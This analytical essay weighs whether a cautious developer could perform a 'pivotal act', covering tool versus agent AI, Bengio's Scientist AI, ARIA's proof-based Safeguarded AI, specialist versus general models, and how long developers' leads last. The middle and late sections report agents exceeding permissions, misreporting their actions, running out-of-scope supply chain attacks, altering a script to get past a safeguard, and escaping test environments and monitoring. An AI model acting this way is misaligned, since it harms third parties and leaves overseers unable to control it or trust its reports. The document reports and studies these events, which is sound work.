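Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects early transformative systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, rather than practise on safe tasks and then make a single leap to a huge one. Developers would then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, with many people involved at first and fewer over time. Training would continue as the systems improved, so good behaviour would have to carry over from each system to a slightly stronger one, rather than from a weak system to an overwhelming one. This reduces the problem described in Yudkowsky's list but doesn't eliminate it, since the first system able to overpower people would still be in a situation no earlier one had faced.

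Christiano also replied that people can use work they couldn't have done themselves, because checking a result is usually much easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a 300-digit number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer instantly. If alignment research were like this, people could ask a powerful AI for ideas and keep only those that passed the check. In his list, Yudkowsky disagrees about pivotal acts, arguing that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that field.

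Some work is easier to check than other work. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and a program can confirm it. Software is harder to check because it can pass every test and still contain a flaw that someone put there on purpose. A claim that a new AI will behave well once it is powerful is harder still, because there are no earlier cases to test it against. Checking helps most when people can confirm an answer without trusting the system that produced it.

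In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a kind of task with bounded resources in a bounded time. He argued that a superintelligent AI need not resemble a single mind with goals. One service might design circuits, another test the designs, and a third look for mistakes in the tests. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could become as capable and flexible as a general AI without any of its parts pursuing long-term goals. AI agents would be among the products available, but progress would not depend on them.

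Drexler's proposal weakens the claim that great ability has to come from one dangerous system, but it offers less to a developer in a hurry. People would have to divide a pivotal act into services and check how they fit together, because harmless parts can add up to something harmful. The people or programs coordinating the services would also make many of the choices that a single agent would have made, so giving all of that coordination to one AI would recreate the single agent.

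### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The simpler one is that agents are faster. A trading tool that needs a person to approve each trade will be slower than an agent that trades on its own, so the tool's owner has a reason to stop requiring approval.

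Agents may also be better at thinking. An AI learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, decide how long to spend on a problem, run experiments, and look things up or use other software. These are all actions, so a system that learns to act well can use the same skill to improve its own predictions. Keeping an AI passive therefore makes it less intelligent as well as less convenient. If Branwen is right, this disadvantage grows as agents get better at directing their own learning.

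Christiano makes a related complaint about genies in the comments under Arbital's entry. A genie needs a person to make every medium-term and long-term decision, which he thinks would rapidly become impractical. The number of decisions can multiply when people need AI advice to make them. If each decision depends on advice from three AI systems, and each system needs one human decision of its own, the number of decisions triples at every stage and reaches 243 at the fifth. Christiano would instead have the AI predict what the person would say and consult them only occasionally.

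He expects most prediction errors to cause ordinary mistakes. An AI that misjudges its user's taste in furniture buys the wrong chair, but it doesn't need much insight to predict that the user would object to being killed. Yudkowsky fears that a powerful search for plans the user would approve will find an extreme one that the user would approve by mistake, with fatal results, even though the AI predicted the approval correctly. He thinks it more likely than not that a cautious genie, which reports its plans and waits for orders, is much easier to build than a sovereign.

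Human involvement is a less serious problem for a pivotal tool than for the corrigible contender in Dai's table. A contender would need thousands of approvals a day for as long as it competed, while a pivotal tool needs them only until its act is complete, although each one uses up some of the lead. Branwen's point about intelligence is a stronger objection to the pivotal tool, because a tool too weak for the act is useless no matter how briefly it has to run.

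### Two programmes for building limited systems

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Training doesn't reward the system for pleasing people or getting things done. The system treats people's statements as evidence about the world and does not simply learn to repeat them.

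Scientist AI considers several theories, weights each one by how well it explains the data, and averages their predictions using those weights. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and Scientist AI has two theories about what would happen. The first has a weight of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm. The second has a weight of 10% and implies a 20% chance. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. If the operators block anything above 1%, they will block this action, although it would have passed under the first theory alone. Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail on agents, and also to help human researchers.

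The guardrail works only if the system has generated the theory that predicts the harm. A second weakness, which follows from Branwen's argument, is that anyone can turn a good enough predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which step is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design, with about $30 million from donors. The 2025 paper proposes the design but does not report results from a working Scientist AI.

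The Safeguarded AI programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, which set aside £59 million for it. David Dalrymple designed the programme around mathematical proof, which makes it an unusually strict version of Christiano's point about checking. For an electricity grid it would work roughly like this:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout or an overloaded line.
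2. A powerful AI that nobody needs to trust designs a controller for the grid. It also produces a proof that, according to the model, the chance of breaking the specification stays below an agreed limit.
3. A small program, simple enough for people to examine thoroughly, checks the proof.
4. Engineers install the controller and monitor the real grid. If it stops behaving as the model predicts, a simpler backup controller takes over.

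The powerful AI never runs the grid. Its designers don't need to know its goals as long as they contain it and let out only the controller and the proof. ARIA divided the work into the mathematical language for the models and proofs, the AI that would use it, and trial applications.

A proof covers only what is in the model. If the modellers left out a way for the controller to cause harm, a valid proof would not rule it out. This is manageable for a power grid, which engineers understand well, but a machine that had to find every GPU in the world would need a model of streets, weather, buildings and people. So the approach gives much stronger assurances for well-understood infrastructure than for the acts in Yudkowsky's examples.

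### Do current systems stay within their task?

The most capable systems of 2026 are general agents that are given a limited task in words, unlike the designs in either programme. Tests of these agents are therefore weak evidence about a purpose-built oracle, but they do show whether an instruction is enough to keep a capable AI within its task.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after concluding that the model was not good enough at staying within its limits. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's tests, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Inaccurate disclosure also makes an agent harder to check, because operators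 who rely on its own account of its work will miss what it leaves out.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in training the company's models to avoid "laziness", meaning stopping before a job is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this, but it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that always finds a way round obstacles will sometimes bypass a limit that its user meant it to respect. OpenAI has to solve this broomstick problem in a product that customers also want to be persistent.

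The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often the earlier GPT-6 Astra left its task during simulated cybersecurity work. It counted completed supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, against targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives these results:

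| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI tested a pre-release version of the model and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The test ran entirely in a simulation, so the model touched no live systems, and it may have behaved differently if it noticed signs that the environment wasn't real. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the public product does this. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

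GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Arbital's entry lists asking the user as one advantage of a task-limited system, but in this test no person was there to refuse.

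OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its own tests, with GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and looked for serious misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* counts 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate works out at about one flag per 1,600 tasks. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get round a safeguard on a live system. It also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

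Both sets of results can be accurate, because ordinary coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while attacking was part of the task in AISI's test. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another. Yudkowsky's worry about training is an extreme case of the same problem, with a much larger gap between the tests and the real task.

Some agents have also gone beyond their tasks outside simulations. In late July, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity. OpenAI said that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the instructions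 had named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident, and in October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply chain attack.

AISI thinks that developers may need to contain and monitor such models as well as train them, but that containment and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The tests also go out of date quickly. AISI had planned to use its most advanced cyber test for several months, but a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI released that model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. These restrict the help users can get, but don't address whether the model keeps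 to the task they give it.

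## Can a specialised AI beat general rivals in the domain that matters?

The agents in those tests are general, but a developer could instead build a specialised system, meaning an AI trained mainly for one domain, such as protein structure or cyber defence. Such a system is not necessarily task-limited, since an AI that only knows how to attack networks could still pursue an open-ended goal. But a careful developer with a smaller budget or a slower method might put everything into the one domain its pivotal act depends on, and be better there than rivals who spread their effort widely. Dai's pivotal tool needs a large capability advantage, and specialising looks like the cheapest way to get one.

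### The domains that decisive acts depend on

The proposed pivotal acts draw on only a few domains. Remotely disabling rivals' hardware requires cyber operations, and building machines that hunt down GPUs requires engineering. Running copies of human researchers as software requires biology and brain emulation. Talking governments or developers into stopping requires persuasion.

These domains differ in how easily a program can check an AI's work. Where checking is easy, an AI can practise millions of times without waiting for people or laboratories, so even a small developer can use computing power to make its AI more skilled.

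| Domain | What a program can check cheaply | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Whether an attack works on a copy of the target | Whether it works on an unfamiliar network that people are defending |
| Biology | Whether a predicted protein structure matches a measured one | Whether a new molecule works in a living cell |
| Brain emulation | Whether software traces nerve cells in brain images as experts do | Whether the emulated brain thinks like the original |
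| Engineering | Whether a design works in a simulation | Whether the machine works in conditions the simulation leaves out |
| Persuasion | Very little | Whether people change their minds and act differently |

Answers are easiest to check in mathematics and competitive programming. Skill in either would not stop a rival by itself, but much of the evidence about specialised AI comes from these two fields.

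### How specialists fared up to 2025

The best-known success of specialisation is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest for predicting the shapes of proteins. It scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other entry. Its designers built knowledge of protein geometry into the program and trained it on a public archive of structures that laboratories had measured. General language models of the time could not do the task.

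Specialised language models did less well. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. GPT-4, a general model OpenAI released the same month, soon beat it on several standard financial tests. In medicine, Google's specially tuned Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 on the same questions by improving only the prompts.

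Comparisons between companies mix up specialisation with differences in size and method. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reduces this problem because OpenAI built all the systems in it. The starting point was o1, a general model that works through problems step by step. On CodeForces, a site for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673, which put it in the 89th percentile of competitors. OpenAI then made a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, in two steps:

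1. It continued o1's training on difficult programming problems, which raised the rating to 1807.
2. Its engineers designed a way of choosing answers. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. With this method the rating rose to 2214, in the 98th percentile.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. A random selection of 50 of its programs would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model, without a selection method designed for the contest. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, and its CodeForces rating was 2724. During training, it had developed its own way of checking a fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs.

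Specialising o1 as o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, but the next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher. OpenAI had given o3 more training, and a specialised version of it might have done even better. The selection methods used in o1-ioi remained useful, and it was mainly the underlying model that became outdated. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used large-scale sampling, grouping and ranking to reach gold level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download.

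Mathematics followed a similar course. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a program can check, and a specialised geometry system together earned a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level with 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Google's model was not purely general, since Google had given it extra training in mathematics and a collection of good solutions to learn from.

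### Biology in 2026

General models have not overtaken specialists everywhere. ProteinGym is a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations change what proteins do, used to test how well programs rank mutations by their effects. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports a new record by a specialist, VenusREM2. Its average rank correlation with the measurements was 0.556, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and 0.038 higher than the previous best.

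*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) describes a benchmark that tested thirteen general models on the same kind of ranking task, mostly with ProteinGym data. The best of them beat most specialists that work from the protein's sequence alone, but not the leading specialist. The general models had no tools and were not built for the task.

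Mungall and Joachimiak also ran their own tests of how well general models interpret proteins. In one, they changed a single amino acid at the site where an enzyme does its chemical work, which should normally disable it, and made the same kind of change at a harmless site as a control. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 classed only 3 of the 58 disabled versions as active, and all 58 controls. In another test, it named a correct protein family for 39 of 45 proteins, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier general model, managed 7.

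The researchers did not measure whether the altered enzymes stopped working or test specialist programs on the same proteins. The models' wrong answers were also worded as confidently as their correct ones. In one case, though, three general models picked a different working site from the one in the standard database, and comparisons with related proteins strongly supported the models' choice.

General models do better when a task needs broad reasoning as well as biological data. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests models on questions that combine scientific knowledge with visual evidence from experiments. Its 24 general models averaged 37.3%, against 25.0% for four models specialised in science, though those averages cover models of very different quality. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares two models trained on the same core biological data. The larger, more general one scored 78.14 on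 predicting protein fluorescence, against 2.57 for the specialist, and 72.70 against 19.79 on classifying enzymes. The general model's developers ran this comparison, and its larger size may explain much of the gap.

*VibeProteinBench* (2026) found that all the models it tested were worse at designing new proteins than at recognising facts about proteins. Pass rates fell sharply between the two tasks, and no model did well at every stage.

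A general model can also use specialist programs as tools. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), two general Claude models used open-source protein models to design small proteins meant to attach to 15 targets, and laboratory tests found ones that worked for 14. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* joins the two kinds of system more closely by connecting ESM3, a protein specialist, to a general language model so that the combination can reason about what a protein does.

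This weakens the strategic value of a specialist. If its developers publish it or sell access, general rivals can use it and combine it with skills the specialist lacks. A specialist gives its owner a lasting lead only if the owner keeps it secret and nobody else builds an equivalent.

### Cyber operations in 2026

General models lead in cyber operations. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first AI to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI later found that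 a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

The network had no defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but was uncertain whether it could succeed against well-defended ones. Rivals in a race to build AGI would presumably be among the better-defended targets.

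Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. The model also improved in other fields. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6, according to Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*. So a model can get much better at hacking without anyone training it for that purpose.

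*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the size of that step. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure the ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw.

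Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the largest models have a less clear advantage in it. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but defenders can run many cheap models in parallel. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms.

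OpenAI provides a rare comparison between a general model and a specialised version of it. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who defend computer systems and checks who they are before giving them access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives OpenAI's own figures:

| Model | CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | ExploitGym: writing working exploits | SEC-bench Pro: long searches for flaws |
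|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (general) | 81.8% | 25.95% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (specialised) | 85.6% | 39.5% | 69.8% |
| Mythos 5 (general) | 83.8% | – | – |

The specialised version was about 50% better at writing exploits. Some of this may reflect willingness more than skill, since OpenAI deliberately made the model less likely to refuse security requests. The first preview, in May 2026, also suggests this, because OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives its CyberGym score as 81.9%, almost identical to the general model's. The specialised model's small lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score that benchmark allows.

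### Red cars and blue cars

Results so far conflict on how much training in one skill improves others, and this is also disputed in discussions of Yudkowsky's 2022 list. Its eighth point is that the methods an AI most easily finds for solving the problems people want solved will readily carry over to problems people would rather it couldn't solve. His example, from his conversation with Ngo, is that an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

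A critic who revisited the list in 2026 thinks the point has proved wrong where it matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic scoring) for particular kinds of task. When they spend more on software engineering, the model improves at software engineering much faster than at anything else. If skills spread readily, the critic argues, companies could train mostly on mathematics, where problems are cheap to produce and check, and the model would also get better at law and programming. Instead they pay for a huge variety of training tasks.

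A defender of the list replied that Yudkowsky never denied that narrow systems exist, since chess programs plainly do. His claim was about AI that can do a great deal of useful work, such as a pivotal act. The defender said that specialised training can push a model slightly ahead of the frontier in one domain, but not far ahead. The best known way to make large gains in one domain is still to improve the model at everything, and a model trained to be a good software engineer also becomes a good lawyer. The defender expected a model trained only on mathematics to learn the quirks of its exercises and eventually stop improving even at mathematics. On this view, companies buy varied tasks because variety makes training work.

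The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a company wanting better mathematics from its next model should add more mathematical training tasks. They disagree about how much progress the company could make this way before it needed general improvement. Another participant, who leaned towards the critic, had hoped that the reasoning training behind o1 and o3 would improve many other skills, and came to expect AGI slightly later when it didn't. That participant also pointed out that nobody in the discussion had figures for how much of the gain from software training carries over to other skills. AI companies have probably measured this, but they rarely publish the results.

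Researchers have run some direct experiments on smaller models. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general model on questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins. Its folding scores rose to between 2.7 and 3.5 times the original model's, and its average accuracy on ten tests unrelated to protein folding rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Training on scrambled or invented structures raised that average by less than one point, so the model had learned something reusable from the real ones. But the general gain was much smaller than the gain in folding, and when they trained a model from a different family on the same questions, its general scores barely changed.

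Specialised training can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Calpha* (2026), a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained a general model to predict protein structures using a ready-made folding component. The model's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, and it still did worse on long proteins than a purely specialist system.

The critic's claim fits these protein experiments, and the defender's fits Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill came from general training. Hacking is close to coding, so it is a good example of a skill that an AI can gain by learning a related one. Predicting how a chain of amino acids folds is much further from anything in ordinary text. How readily one skill carries over to another probably depends on the two skills, so neither side's answer is likely to hold for every domain that a pivotal act might need.

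### When a specialist wins

A simple calculation shows why this matters to a careful developer. Suppose a general rival spends G units of computing power on training, and a share t of that is as useful in the chosen domain as direct practice would be. A specialist spends S units on the domain alone. The specialist is better there if

S > t × G.

Suppose a general rival gets 100 units of training and a specialist gets 8, all in the domain that matters. The two are level if 8% of the rival's training transfers to that domain. If only 5% transfers, the rival has the equivalent of 5 units there and the specialist wins, but at 20% the rival has the equivalent of 20 and the specialist loses.

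A specialist's lead shrinks if its rival's spending grows faster than its own. If the rival's spending triples every year and the specialist's stays the same, a specialist that starts ahead at 5% will be overtaken in about five months. To avoid this, it must either increase its spending as fast as the general developers it was trying to avoid competing with, or finish its pivotal act before they catch up.

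A specialist needs less training of its own if it starts from a general model. If that model took B units to train, those units also transfer to the domain, so the specialist wins if S > t × (G − B). With 20% transfer, a 70-unit base model and a 100-unit rival, the specialist needs more than 6 units of its own, instead of more than 20 if it started from nothing. A company that specialises its own best model has no gap to make up. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-5.5-Cyber. But a rival can do the same, and if both add equal amounts of specialised training, the one with the better general model wins.

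The transfer share t is the least certain number here. It should be higher when:

- the domain resembles things the general model already practises, as hacking resembles coding;
- much of what people know about the domain is written down in ordinary language;
- the work combines several fields, or needs planning and judgement;
- specialist programs are available for the general model to use as tools.

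t should be lower when the data look nothing like text, when the best methods need a purpose-built program, or when the most useful data are secret. Quick automatic checks do not change t directly, but they help the specialist turn its own spending into skill. A shortage of data has the opposite effect, because after some point extra computing power only makes the specialist memorise its examples. The formula leaves out data shortages and good ideas, though good ideas did as much for AlphaFold as computing power did.

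By these measures, persuasion and cyber operations are poor domains for a small specialised model. General models learn about people and code from most of their training data, so a developer would need a base model close to the frontier to stay ahead in either. Protein structure prediction is a better domain, but nobody has proposed a pivotal act that needs only protein structures.

A specialised AI may have a better chance against general rivals in brain emulation, because images of brain tissue look nothing like text and a program can check the tracing of nerve cells against experts' work. However, Yudkowsky's version of the pivotal act also requires many kinds of engineering, from the scanner to the software that runs the emulated brains. A team could divide that work among several specialised AIs, as Drexler's AI services would, but general models are better at coordinating them.

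## Does any developer have a large enough lead to spend on safety?

Whether the AI is specialised or general, the time that safety adds plus the time the pivotal act takes must be less than the developer's lead. Nobody can measure a lead in the race to AGI before AGI exists, but researchers have measured how long developers have taken to match each other's models.

### How quickly rivals catch up

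Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to June 2026. A typical model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest of any model after GPT-4.

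These figures track models, and a company can replace its own leading model, so they may understate how long a company stays ahead. They may also overstate it, because they don't show when a rival catches up without overtaking.

The gaps are longer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

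For disabling rivals' hardware, cyber skills matter more than a general capability score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of cyber tests.

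A lead can be measured only at a level of capability that the follower has already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match it. This helps to explain why CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, could call GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models even though it was only months behind.

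### What public releases hide

These estimates compare released models, but a developer would use its best internal model for a pivotal act. OpenAI concluded on August 7, 2026 that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, dates the start of its release to September 3, almost four weeks later. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it. Rivals have unreleased models too, so a company's true lead could be longer or shorter than its lead in released models, and it may not find out until a rival announces something.

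*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they can see. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may be an error, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

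Followers also depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American releases. They can train on a better model's outputs (distillation), copy efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, buy the same training material more cheaply, or read published research. Spies can also steal secrets or the model itself.

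A developer that kept its best model secret would therefore give its followers less to learn from. The gap would widen slowly at first, because they could still learn from everything already public. But theft could wipe out the lead in a day. When OpenAI tried to seal its training environment, its testing agents found flaws in almost every service that still had a connection to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Those flaws let AI agents out, which is different from letting thieves in, but they suggest that a company can't assume its secrets are safe.

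### How large a tax these leads allow

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the developer has 12 months of work left, not counting safety work, and the act takes two months. The highest acceptable tax is the lead minus the length of the act, divided by 12.

| Rival that sets the deadline | Lead | Highest tax if the act is instant | Highest tax if the act takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
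| Another leading company | 7 weeks | 13% | None; the act itself takes too long |
| Open-weight developers | 4 months | 33% | 17% |
| Chinese developers | 7 months | 58% | 42% |
| Chinese developers who can't learn from American releases | 13 months | 108% | 92% |

If the act takes two months, only the last row leaves room for Yudkowsky's minimum estimate of 50%, and that row applies only if every leading American company holds back together. A company acting alone has the seven-week lead in the top row, unless its strongest rivals are just as careful.

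The percentages depend on how much work is left. With 24 months to go, each one halves. With three months to go, a four-month lead and a two-month act would leave room for a 67% tax, so the same lead allows a larger tax when a developer is closer to AGI. But the leads come from today's models, and the gaps between developers may be different when AGI is close.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rich company can partly make up for this by buying more chips. If a developer had a fixed supply of chips and monitored all of its work, a year's work would take up to 2.4 months longer. That delay would exceed a seven-week lead, and it doesn't include any safety work other than monitoring.

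### What developers did when safety cost them time

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the table, because equal rivals would soon overtake a company that stopped. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead does little to constrain the company when leads last a few weeks.

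Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI suspended much of its research that let models run code or reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In August, Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

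OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on October 1. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

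The pause has ended, but some of the burden remains because OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. It plans to continue until it thinks its safeguards are adequate.

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half of the seven-week median. There is little sign that rivals gained from them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, a delay of two and a half to seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) puts the margin at 5.5%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led Epoch AI's index that month.

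This doesn't show that a developer could keep its lead under a large safety tax. Anthropic had also paused some of its own training, which reduced any advantage it could have gained. And a 50% tax would add six months to a 12-month project, about seven times as long as OpenAI's two pauses together.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow down on purpose. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment. His plan, as described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, begins with outside evaluators working inside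 each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with the rest of the world.

Amodei's year or two is far longer than any one company's lead, so his plan needs companies to slow down together. Their shared lead over China then limits how long they can slow down, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts this. He also wants to extend that lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation.

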